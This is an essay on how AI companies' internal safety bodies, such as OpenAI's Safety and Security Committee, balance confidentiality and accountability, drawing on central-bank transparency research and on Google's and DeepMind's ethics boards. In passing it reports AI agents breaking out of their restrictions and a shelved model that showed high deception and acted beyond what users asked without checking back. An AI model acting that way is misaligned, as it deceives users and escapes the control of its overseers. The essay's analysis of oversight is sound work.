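# Confidentiality and Accountability in the Deliberations of AI Companies' Internal Safety Bodies

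## What are these bodies, and what about them can be kept secret?

Several AI companies have set up boards, committees, trusts and advisory councils to check their own decisions on safety and ethics. These oversight bodies may review a new model before release, advise the directors, elect some of them, or overrule the company on a narrow class of questions. Most deliberate in private. The case for privacy is that members can speak more frankly and look at dangerous or commercially sensitive material, while the case against it is that outsiders have trouble telling whether the body does its job, or whether it has the power to.

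OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final say on such releases, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account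 that draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

Outsiders can infer that the committee let Astra through, and they have plenty of test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long and covers jailbreaks, deception, attempts to evade monitoring, and outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But outsiders cannot learn from test results what the committee made of them, including whether a member wanted to wait or whether some safeguard exists only because the committee insisted on it. They may not even be able to tell whether the committee argued for a month or signed off in ten minutes. Сизов noted that, a week after the release, Kolter had not commented publicly on a recent series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their restrictions.

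### Bodies with very different powers

"Safety board" is a loose label. Roughly in order of power, companies have tried the following:

- An advisory council gives opinions that the company is free to ignore. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) had eight members and lasted a week after its announcement in 2019.
- An internal review board consists of staff who examine a model or a publication before it goes out. One is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which, as OpenAI (2025) noted on releasing its o3 and o4-mini models, reviewed the results of the tests for dangerous capabilities.
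- A board committee is a handful of directors with a delegated task, like the SSC.
- A full board of directors can replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023.
- A trust can elect directors without running anything itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of that company's board.
- A quasi-court hears cases and issues rulings that bind the company, which is what Meta's Oversight Board does for posts on Facebook and Instagram.

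The order is only rough, because the bodies with the broadest powers do not always hold them most firmly. When Schuett, Reuel and Carlier surveyed the field in 2023 for *How to design an AI ethics board*, Meta's board was the only ethics board they found whose decisions bound a company in practice, but it ruled on little besides content moderation. OpenAI's directors had about as much formal authority as company law offers, but Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount how the directors reversed themselves within five days under pressure from investors and staff.

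A body's powers can also change while its name stays the same, so knowing that it exists is not enough to know what it can do. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC that May, the committee's job was to advise the full board, and its members included Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would examine. By September 2026 it had the final say on releases.

### Six things that can be public or secret

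A company can disclose some parts of a safety body's workings and keep others secret, so calling the whole body "secret" or "transparent" is imprecise. At least six parts are worth distinguishing.

| What can be open or closed | What an outsider would learn | A known case |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who sits on the body and who chose them | Open: OpenAI announces who joins the SSC |
| Rules and powers | What the body may decide, and whether the company can override it | Open: Meta's Oversight Board has public bylaws |
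| Evidence received | What the members saw, and who selected it | Unclear: the Astra system card need not match what the SSC saw |
| Deliberation | Who argued what, and how each member voted | Closed: Meta's Oversight Board does not publish its minutes |
| Decisions with reasons | What the body concluded and why | Open in part: OpenAI explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| What the company did next | Whether the decision changed anything | Open in part: anyone can see a release, but not every condition attached to it |

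GPT-6.1 Astra shows how easily these parts are confused with one another. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it without checking back. Her explanation is fairly frank, but it does not establish which body made the decision. The SSC may have forced it, or may have heard about it afterwards.

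Arguments about openness at AI companies often go wrong because the two sides have different rows of the table in mind. A critic asks why a committee approved a model, and the company points to its test results. A defender of closed meetings says members need room to change their minds, which is a reason to close the deliberation but not to withhold the charter. Some people inside these bodies don't emphasize deliberation either. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), which is otherwise mostly about the risk of losing control of AI. That standard depends on evidence and on what the company does next, so a company could meet it without releasing any minutes.

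Process transparency means disclosing the deliberation itself, through minutes, transcripts or named votes. Rationale transparency means disclosing a decision and the reasons for it while keeping the discussion private. A court that publishes its judgments but deliberates in private has rationale transparency without process transparency.

Mixed forms also exist. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week and does not release them, though it has sometimes let reporters sit in on meetings. Google's ATEAC planned to publish a report summarizing its discussions, which would have revealed something about the arguments but not necessarily who made them. The weakness of rationale transparency is that the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and detecting the difference usually requires seeing the record or hearing from someone who has.

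### Accountable to whom?

Openness and accountability are different. Under the standard definition, which the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these is missing, there is no accountability. A company that publishes a long safety document is being transparent, but on Bovens's account it is not accountable unless someone in particular can ask it follow-up questions and act on the answers.

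The forum can be the public, but it can also be a regulator or a court, both of which can demand documents that newspapers never see. Shareholders can be the forum too. Fan and Nguyen point out that the board of a venture-backed startup answers to its stockholders, who are often a small group of investment firms. Staff can also take this role. In November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter telling the directors that they were incapable of overseeing the company, and threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. In the letter, the employees judged the directors and threatened consequences, but did little to question them.

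In this scheme, an oversight body is both a forum, to which the company's managers must explain themselves, and an actor, which must explain itself to somebody else. Secrecy may let the body question managers more sharply, but it also keeps others from questioning the body.

A company can easily be given a forum to answer to while its safety committee has none. In November 2026 OpenAI began giving four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) inside access, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are to evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. This gives the company a real forum other than the public, but the forum's task is to assess models and systems, not whether the SSC handled a release well.

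### The choices a company makes when it designs a body

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what resources it has. The responsibilities they list are advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethics principles, and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. A board could take on several of these, and each exposes it to different confidential material.

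A body's legal form probably matters most for secrecy. An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can make its decisions enforceable. Its members are less exposed to pressure from within the company, but they have to rely on public information and whatever the company shares. The company can withhold information, slant it, or bury it in a long document. An internal board gets information more easily and understands how the company works. But senior management can dissolve it, and its members have less protection when they push an unwelcome view, so outsiders have less reason to take their word.

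Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove a body's members over the substance of their decisions. They also prefer indirect funding, such as Meta's practice of paying several years' money in advance into a trust that supports its Oversight Board.

Their treatment of binding power implies, though they do not say so, that an advisory council loses most of its leverage when its members sign strict confidentiality agreements. Even an external board with a contract cannot make a company obey, since the worst legal result is liability for breach. When a board's decisions do not bind at all, it can still publish its view and hope for an outcry, members can resign in protest, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can put pressure on the company. Nearly all of these depend on people outside the board finding out about the disagreement. A committee that can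 vote down a release keeps its power even when it deliberates in secret.

Schuett and colleagues list options and give reasoning for them, but do not test which ones work. They say little about records. What to write down, what to publish and who may read it come last among their eleven procedural questions, and they describe what Meta, Google and the policing-technology company Axon did or planned without recommending any of it. They also leave open who should oversee the board itself, though they raise the idea of a central "meta oversight board". In Bovens's terms, they design the forum in detail but say little about its own accountability.

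### Reasons for secrecy

Nearly every choice about what to keep confidential involves trade-offs among candor, leak risk and public verifiability. Candor is the willingness of members and staff to state doubts, bad news and dissent. Leak risk is the chance that confidential material gets out without authorization, along with the effect of that chance on what people say and write down. Public verifiability is how well outsiders can confirm a body's powers and actions. Whether privacy improves candor is a question for research on committees, and the answer is less obvious than supporters and critics of confidentiality tend to assume.

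Candor matters among staff as well as committee members, because a committee relies on people lower down to report bad news. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said the handling of the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak, denied having leaked material to the press, and complained of rumors about a board-level memo that nobody had raised with them. This is one side's account of a contested dispute, but it suggests that suspicion about leaks can fall on the people a safety committee depends on for information, even when the committee's own meetings are private.

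Some reasons for secrecy would hold even if members spoke just as candidly in public. A body that advises on fundraising or a merger will see commercially sensitive plans, and one that takes complaints from whistleblowers will hold personal data. Some findings would also help an attacker. Writers on AI call these information hazards, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could write the company's policy for handling them. These reasons justify removing specific material from a record, but they do not obviously justify closing the whole record. Some material also needs to stay secret for longer than other material. A product plan is out of date within months, while a method for breaking widely used encryption stays dangerous until everyone has stopped using that encryption.

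Anthropic and OpenAI described a current case of that last example in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to such encryption in the first half of 2027. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They did not name any algorithm, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

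It is hard to fault them for withholding the methods, but doing so made it harder for others to judge how serious the problem was. Three days earlier, three federal bodies had said in a joint notice that they found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Without access to the evidence, readers could not work out for themselves which notice was more accurate.

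The companies did have a forum in the US officials they consulted closely on what to disclose and when. Those officials could ask questions that the public could not. Whether this amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense depends on what the officials could have done if they disliked the answers, and the statement describes only consultation. It also mentions no board, committee or trust at either company. The danger of the findings is a good reason to hide the algorithm and the attack, but not to hide who inside each company decided to restrict the findings, under what rules, and whether the SSC or the LTBT was involved, because none of that would help anyone break a cipher.

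## Do committee members speak and judge better in private?

The usual argument for closed meetings is that people float half-formed ideas, admit ignorance and change their minds more readily when no outsider is listening. Most economists' models of this start from career concerns, meaning that a committee member wants a good decision but also wants to look competent to whoever controls the next job or term. What those people can observe then affects what the member says. Small changes in the models' assumptions can make secrecy harmful instead of helpful.

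### What the models assume and predict

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between letting outsiders see what an expert recommended and letting them see the consequences. In the model, an expert receives a private signal about the state of the world and recommends one of two actions. Able experts get more accurate signals, but nobody, including the expert, knows who is able, and the expert cares only about looking able. Showing outsiders the consequences helps because it gives the expert a reason to try to be right. But showing them the recommendation can do harm, because able experts are often more likely to recommend one of the actions, which gives every expert a reason to recommend it.

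The paper's numerical example can be applied to a release decision. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer always recognizes a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one, and a poor reviewer guesses every time. If a reviewer calls a model dangerous, outsiders who assume that reviewers report honestly will put the chance that the reviewer is able at 2/3 if the model proves dangerous and 1/2 if it proves safe. If the reviewer calls it safe, the figures are 0 and 1/2. Calling the model dangerous is never worse for the reviewer's reputation than calling it safe, and is sometimes better, so every reviewer does it regardless of the evidence and is right half the time. If outsiders learn only whether the reviewer was right, reviewers do best by following the evidence, and are right 5/8 of the time.

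Experts feel pressure to give whichever answer makes them look skilled. A company would get false alarms if it admires people who spot dangers, and false reassurance if it admires people who can tell real dangers from imaginary ones. Prat shows that this harm arises only when one answer is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. Otherwise experts stay honest, and seeing their recommendations helps outsiders judge which experts are good.

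In this model, the fear of being visibly wrong limits conformity. Publishing recommendations is therefore riskier when their consequences are harder to see, and Prat concludes that recommendations should not be published before the consequences are visible. Swedish law works roughly this way, since citizens cannot see the papers behind a public decision until the authorities have carried it out. AI companies would find this advice hard to apply to a blocked release, which has no visible consequences. Outsiders will probably never learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it, so they cannot judge whether the people who argued for or against shelving it were right.

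*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a group whose members pool their information before voting on a project. The members start with the same view of the project, care about its value, and want outsiders to think them well informed. Able members tend to see the same truth, so open disagreement suggests that somebody is mistaken, and the committee presents a united front even if its members disagreed in private. Concern for reputation also makes it more attractive to decide against the initial view. A committee would do this only if its members' information strongly agreed, so the decision makes all of them look well informed. Closing the meeting doesn't remove this incentive, since outsiders still see the decision.

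Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, looks at committees that vote without discussion. When votes are secret, outsiders judge each member by the group's decision, and members lean toward the outcome that the voting rule favors. In one example, a reform needs a supermajority, and members vote against it more often than they would in public. One explanation is that a reform that passes must have had nearly everyone's vote, while a failed one reveals little about any single member, so members are less exposed if it fails. By this logic, if a company requires a supermajority to stop a launch, secrecy makes the committee less likely to stop one. Levy also finds that secrecy can produce better decisions than openness if the voting rule suits it.

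David Stasavage's *Polarization and Publicity* (2007) examines committee members who represent a constituency. In public, such members use their positions to prove their loyalty and may ignore what they privately know, so the debate can fail to reduce divisions in its audience. In private they have less reason to posture, but a biased member can also serve their own side unnoticed. On an AI company's safety body, a safety campaigner and a former investor might compromise in private but posture in front of an audience.

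In all of these models, members get their information without effort. In *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012), members must instead work to become informed, and openness makes them work harder and decide correctly more often. Anyone who has to read a long safety file before a meeting must make the same kind of effort.

### When is it worth speaking up?

In a hypothetical case, a committee member thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a planned release is harmful. The member values stopping a harmful release at 10 units, and speaking up has a 0.4 chance of changing the outcome, so the expected benefit of speaking is 0.3 × 10 × 0.4 = 1.2. Speaking also has drawbacks, such as an awkward meeting or a reputation for being alarmist. If the member puts these drawbacks at 0.5 in private and 2 in public, speaking brings a net gain of 0.7 in private and a net loss of 0.8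 in public. The member therefore speaks up only in private.

Now suppose that a public record also shows who kept quiet, and that a member who said nothing before a harmful release later suffers blame worth 6. The expected blame for silence is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Avoiding it raises the benefit of speaking in public from 1.2 to 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0. This exceeds the 2 that the member loses by speaking, so the member speaks in public as well as in private.

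With the same numbers, a member will speak in private if they think the chance of harm is above 12.5 percent. In public, the threshold is 50 percent without later blame and 20 percent with it. So publicity silences tentative doubts, and the prospect of blame brings back most of them. Doubts between 12.5 and 20 percent still go unspoken, and these may be the most useful ones early in a review, when there is still time to run another test.

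The member's influence matters as much as the secrecy. On an advisory council that the company can ignore, the chance of changing the outcome might be 0.1 instead of 0.4, which makes speaking worth only 0.3. The member then stays silent even in private. In public, where the member can be blamed for silence, speaking is worth 2.1 and has a downside of 2, so the member just about speaks. At least with these numbers, privacy discourages members of a weak body from speaking, contrary to the standard argument for it. Much depends on the blame, though, which requires a harm that people can trace to the release and a record of who stayed silent.

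### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Most of the field evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its nineteen members are the seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, and twelve of the nineteen vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff later erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but they had already typed up the discussions, and they kept the transcripts.

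According to Hansen, McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2017), most committee members learned that transcripts of their meetings existed on a conference call in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed over its secrecy. Chairman Alan Greenspan had argued to Congress that publishing such material would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nonetheless soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (2015), transparency laws from the mid-1970s should have forced disclosure much earlier, but the committee had found ways around them.

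In 1993, Fed committee members learned that their discussions would be published after a five-year delay. They had neither chosen nor expected this change, so researchers can compare how the same people talked before and after it. The comparison is narrower than one between secrecy and openness, because the Fed already published how members voted.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined 72 meetings under Greenspan between 1989 and 1997 and found that members voiced less disagreement with his proposals once they knew the transcripts would be published. A working version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported this pattern for both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's hint about its next move. A VoxEU column about the findings describes how prepared statements replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions.

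A body that publishes only its votes can look far more united than it is, so it made sense to count what members said as well as how they voted. Meade (2005) found that members of Greenspan's committee formally dissented about 7.5 percent of the time but voiced disagreement over the interest rate about 30 percent of the time. The US Supreme Court of the late 1800s had a similar gap, with 9 percent dissent in its official decisions and 40 percent in its private conferences.

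Hansen and colleagues looked for benefits as well as harms. They compared how the nineteen members serving in late 1993 spoke in the four years before and the four years after, counting words and questions and using a statistical method to sort vocabulary into topics. They analyzed the round in which members report on the economy, mostly from prepared remarks, separately from the looser debate about what to do, which Greenspan opened by giving his own view.

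Members began to give longer speeches and argue back and forth less. In the policy debate they made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, but spoke 30 percent more words and cited 45 percent more numbers. Some of this change may have other causes. Fed staff lightly edited the later transcripts, which might have removed short interjections, and the economy was changing too.

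To deal with that, the researchers compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings, assuming that newcomers have more reason to build a reputation. The results compare a newcomer with a colleague who had twenty more years in the Fed system, and are given as a share of the average before the change. In the economic round, newcomers' use of numbers rose by an extra 48 percent and they raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they were preparing harder. In the policy debate, they asked an extra 52 percent fewer questions, kept to a narrower set of topics, and their estimated chance of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5 percent. A placebo test that used October 1990 as the date of the change found almost no effects.

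The effect on dissent is smaller than Greenspan's warning suggests. Across all nineteen members, the estimated chance of dissent did not change detectably, and only the gap between newcomers and veterans changed. When Hansen and colleagues applied their newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's dissent measure, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The drop in questions is much larger, and probably closer to what Greenspan was worried about.

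They also tried to work out whether the debate improved or worsened overall by checking whose topics colleagues picked up. After 1993, the topics newcomers discussed better predicted what the others, including Greenspan, discussed at the next meeting. The researchers infer that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That inference is reasonable, though colleagues can pick up bad ideas as easily as good ones.

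*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) comes closer to judging the decisions themselves. It uses deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how much each member valued reputation, then calculates how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without public transcripts. By this measure, public transcripts improved recommendations overall and in recessions, but worsened them in booms. They helped mainly because members with a standing preference for loose or tight money suppressed it to look competent and unbiased, a benefit that Greenspan's complaint leaves out. The estimates depend on a model in which some members see the state of the economy perfectly, and the same model defines which policy was right.

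Using Fed transcripts from 1978 to 2007, Gardner and Woolley (2017) found in *Enhancing the Fed’s transparency didn’t hurt its deliberations* that leadership had more effect than transparency on how committee members deliberated. There is fair evidence that publishing transcripts after a delay made the committee's discussions stiffer, but little evidence that it made decisions worse.

### A committee in the laboratory

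*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) reports an experiment with 132 students in Zurich, in which committees guessed whether a jar was blue or red. The experimenters knew the right answer, whereas nobody knows for certain what the right interest rate was in 1994. Each committee had two voters, and a third student observed them. A quarter of voters were well informed and saw a ball that always matched the jar's color. The rest saw a ball that matched it 55 percent of the time. The voters told each other what they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red if both voted for it, and blue otherwise. Voters earned more money the more likely the observer thought they were to be well informed, and nothing for getting the jar right.

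| What the observer saw | Errors when blue (the default) was right | Errors when red was right | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The votes and the whole discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When their chat was private, 92 percent of voters told their partner how well informed they were, almost always truthfully. When the observer could read the chat, only half did, and half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Poorly informed voters also kept their first guess more often, because switching would have revealed how little they knew.

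Publishing votes while hiding the discussion (the middle row) should in theory have worked as well as complete secrecy, but it did nearly as badly as full openness. Under this arrangement, 19 percent of well-informed voters lied to their partner about the color they had seen. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that they kept the information to themselves to stand out from the others, which named votes made possible.

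Openness mostly made committees worse at departing from the default, and it made them better at keeping to it. If a lab releases a model unless the whole committee objects, openness would therefore mean fewer justified objections. It could make the lab more cautious if release requires the whole committee's agreement, because there would be fewer reckless releases. Fehrler and Hughes point out that their result is the opposite of Levy's, in which secrecy favors the status quo, so a designer would need to check which assumptions fit before relying on either. The students also had no stake in the answer, whereas most safety committee members presumably care whether a model hurts somebody.

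### Where the argument goes when outsiders come in

Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that a committee forced to publish verbatim transcripts will settle its disagreements in informal pre-meetings, and they interpret the Fed's behavior after 1993 this way. Some support comes from Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. But pre-meetings can't be the whole explanation, because Hansen and colleagues' results got stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, who worked away from Washington and had fewer chances to talk privately beforehand.

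The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires US federal agencies run by boards or commissions to meet in public, with exceptions. It also stops a whole board from gathering privately beforehand, but two members can still talk. In 1984 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, concluded that the Act had weakened collective discussion and that members increasingly dealt with one another separately, through staff or on paper. Much of the evidence is testimony from officials, who had reasons to dislike the rule, but it fits the models.

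The FOMC does not consider itself bound by the Act, but it holds its closed meetings under similar rules. An AI company's safety committee has no such rules. If a company promised to publish its committee's minutes, members could settle everything by phone before the meeting, and the minutes would be less informative than a confidential record of a real argument.

### Published reasons in place of open proceedings

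If opening a committee's meetings moves the discussion elsewhere, a company might publish the reasons for its decisions instead. De Fine Licht, Naurin, Esaiasson and Gilljam tested how people respond to this approach in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). They gave participants descriptions of decisions about schools and varied how open the process was. Participants accepted closed-door decisions followed by careful reasons about as readily as decisions made openly. Openness increased acceptance further only when the public discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate, which real meetings seldom do.

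This supports rationale transparency as a way to win acceptance, but it is weak evidence on whether it makes a body easier to check. A participant reading about a school cannot tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A company could win the same acceptance by giving good reasons that played no part in its decision.

In a 2014 review for the Bank of England, Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, recommended promptly publishing the decision, a summary of the reasons and each member's vote. The World Economic Forum's *How can we improve central bank transparency?* (2015) backed the idea and suggested releasing minutes a week later. Schonhardt-Bailey, in *Warsh Review*, praised Warsh's review for defending genuine deliberation against the assumption that more transparency is always better.

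The Zurich experiment is a reason to worry about the named votes in that package, though the Bank's record eases that worry. Meade reports that the Bank's rate-setters formally dissented about 17 percent of the time in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the Fed's rate, even though their individual votes were public. Each member answers for their own vote, and the chair is less dominant than at the Fed. A safety committee that worked this way could probably publish names and still hear disagreement.

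### What privacy can shelter

Before 1993 the FOMC's members thought their discussions were confidential, so the early transcripts also show how people behave in private. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) assembled records of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 for *How Monetary Policy Is Made*. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), UT Austin's summary of the research, the chair's preferred policy change passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, and other members' preferences had little effect. Discussion still influenced how members framed the options and weighed the risks, but when they disagreed at the end, the chair usually won.

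Some of this was deference. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said in the 1980s that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed would tend to oppose the governors more mildly. He was describing meetings that all the participants believed were confidential.

Privacy also hides bargains. Meade found that the "bias" helped Greenspan's committee reach consensus, since a member who lost on the interest rate could get a statement that leaned toward their view. That seems harmless. On a safety committee, a member might similarly drop an objection to a launch in return for a promise of more testing afterwards. This could be a sensible compromise or a polite way of giving up, and outsiders who see only a unanimous approval cannot tell which.

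Groupthink is harder to blame on secrecy. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Fed, cited scarce dissenting votes and increasingly uniform public statements as evidence that the range of views at the Fed had narrowed. This happened while members knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published after five years. If Lacker is right, publishing transcripts after a delay does not prevent groupthink, and keeping them secret would not have prevented it either.

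### From central bankers to company appointees

In the models, secrecy works by hiding what members say from the people they want to impress. For a central banker, many of those people are outside the room, such as other economists, investors and politicians. For a member whom an AI company picks and pays, the most important person to impress may be the chief executive, who might sit in the meeting or hear about it the same evening. Shutting out the public then hides nothing from the person who decides on reappointment, and it removes an audience that might have rewarded the member for holding out. In the worked example, the penalty for private dissent would be 2 instead of 0.5, with no blame for silence to offset it, so the member would say nothing.

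OpenAI's SSC had this weakness from the start, since Altman was one of its members. Fed governors have more protection, because their full term is fourteen years and they need the approval of the US president and the Senate, not of a company they oversee. The regional presidents serve five-year terms and need the governors' approval, and Roos's remark suggests that even this mild dependence softened their opposition. Members of AI companies' safety bodies vary just as much in their independence. A professor such as Kolter can displease OpenAI and keep his university job, while a staff member on its Safety Advisory Group risks losing their only job. The Fed results therefore probably apply better to the professor than to the staff member.

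Members also need information to prepare with. FOMC members get staff forecasts before each meeting, the regional presidents have their own research staff, and data such as the unemployment rate is public. A company's safety committee mostly sees what the company shows it. Publicity might make its members read their papers more carefully, but it would not help them notice a test result missing from those papers.

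The FOMC meets eight times a year and finds out fairly soon how the economy did. Major AI model releases are less frequent, the worst harms are rarer still, and a cautious decision may never be proved right. By Prat's argument, such poor feedback makes it riskier to publish what individual members recommended. That is a reason to leave names out of any prompt disclosure, even if the full record is published years later.

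Members of most company-appointed bodies would probably speak more candidly if management were kept out of some discussions than if the public were kept out of all of them. Neither the Fed studies nor the Zurich experiment tests this directly, because both vary only what outsiders can see.

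## What happened to advisory boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon?

Between 2014 and 2019, Google, the AI lab DeepMind, and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up four boards to advise on or control their technology. Three had no formal power, so their influence depended mostly on what their members knew and could say in public. The fourth may have had a great deal of power, but its terms were secret.

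### Nine days at Google

Google announced its external advisory council, ATEAC, on March 26, 2019. Kent Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote that it would consider hard cases under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker, Google's head of global affairs, named all eight members:

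- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- De Kai, a computer scientist
- Dyan Gibbens, who ran a startup working on unmanned systems for energy and defense
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

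The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. *Google launches global council to advise on AI, tech ethics* (The Japan Times, 2019) reported that the summary was due at the end of the year. Members could also share general lessons in their other work.

On April 1, Google staff published a letter demanding James's removal over her views on transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported almost a thousand signatures that day, including those of academics and people from other tech companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Google employees, roughly one in forty of the about 100,000 staff then at Google's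 parent company, Alphabet. Acquisti had already stepped down. According to Business Insider, he said the council was not the right forum for him.

On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it before the members had met. In a note added to the top of Walker's post, the company wrote that the council could not function as Google had wanted "in the current environment".

People close to these events disagree about what went wrong. James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, blamed intolerance and argued that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who opposed the appointment, praised the people she had worked with for demanding something better than "ethics-washing", or using talk of ethics as cover for business as usual. Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019), which quoted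 her, called the cancellation a win for collective action. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, thought everyone would be less safe without the council, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf people had attacked it.

By publishing the members' names, Google made it possible for people to petition against one of them. But it had published almost nothing else except a short description of the council's task. The council had no rulings or record to go on, so people judged it by who was on it.

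Google chose the council's members privately. According to Bryson, the company wanted people who knew things it did not, came from varied backgrounds, and would be blunt but willing to listen. Nobody was meant to represent a particular group. These criteria are defensible, but Google's announcement did not mention them, and Bryson described them only after the council had collapsed. The members learned who their colleagues were from a late email. If Google had asked for comments on a list of candidates, it would probably have heard the objections to James before committing to her.

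The council's weakness best explains why it ended so quickly. Bryson wrote that Google never meant it to have executive control. Its first meeting was to spend a whole day testing a draft policy on face recognition, which was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from each member. That might have been useful, but Google could cancel it without breaking a contract or losing a decision it needed. The selection of members started the dispute, and Google then had little reason to keep the council. Because the council never met, its end is not evidence about whether a closed meeting would have produced good advice.

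The staff who signed the letter had no formal role in overseeing Google's ethics, but they got the company to make a decision within days.

### DeepMind's unnamed board

Google had already done nearly the opposite with DeepMind's ethics board, whose members it never named. DeepMind had insisted on the board when Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. Within weeks, *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) described speculation that ranged from a robot army to better web search.

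*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, cited a person familiar with the deal who said that both companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, whenever DeepMind created it. Another source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

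If Hodson's source was right, this was by far the most powerful of the four boards. But its power applied only to AGI, which did not exist yet, so the board may have had nothing to control until somebody decided that a particular system counted as AGI. Outsiders do not know who would have made that decision.

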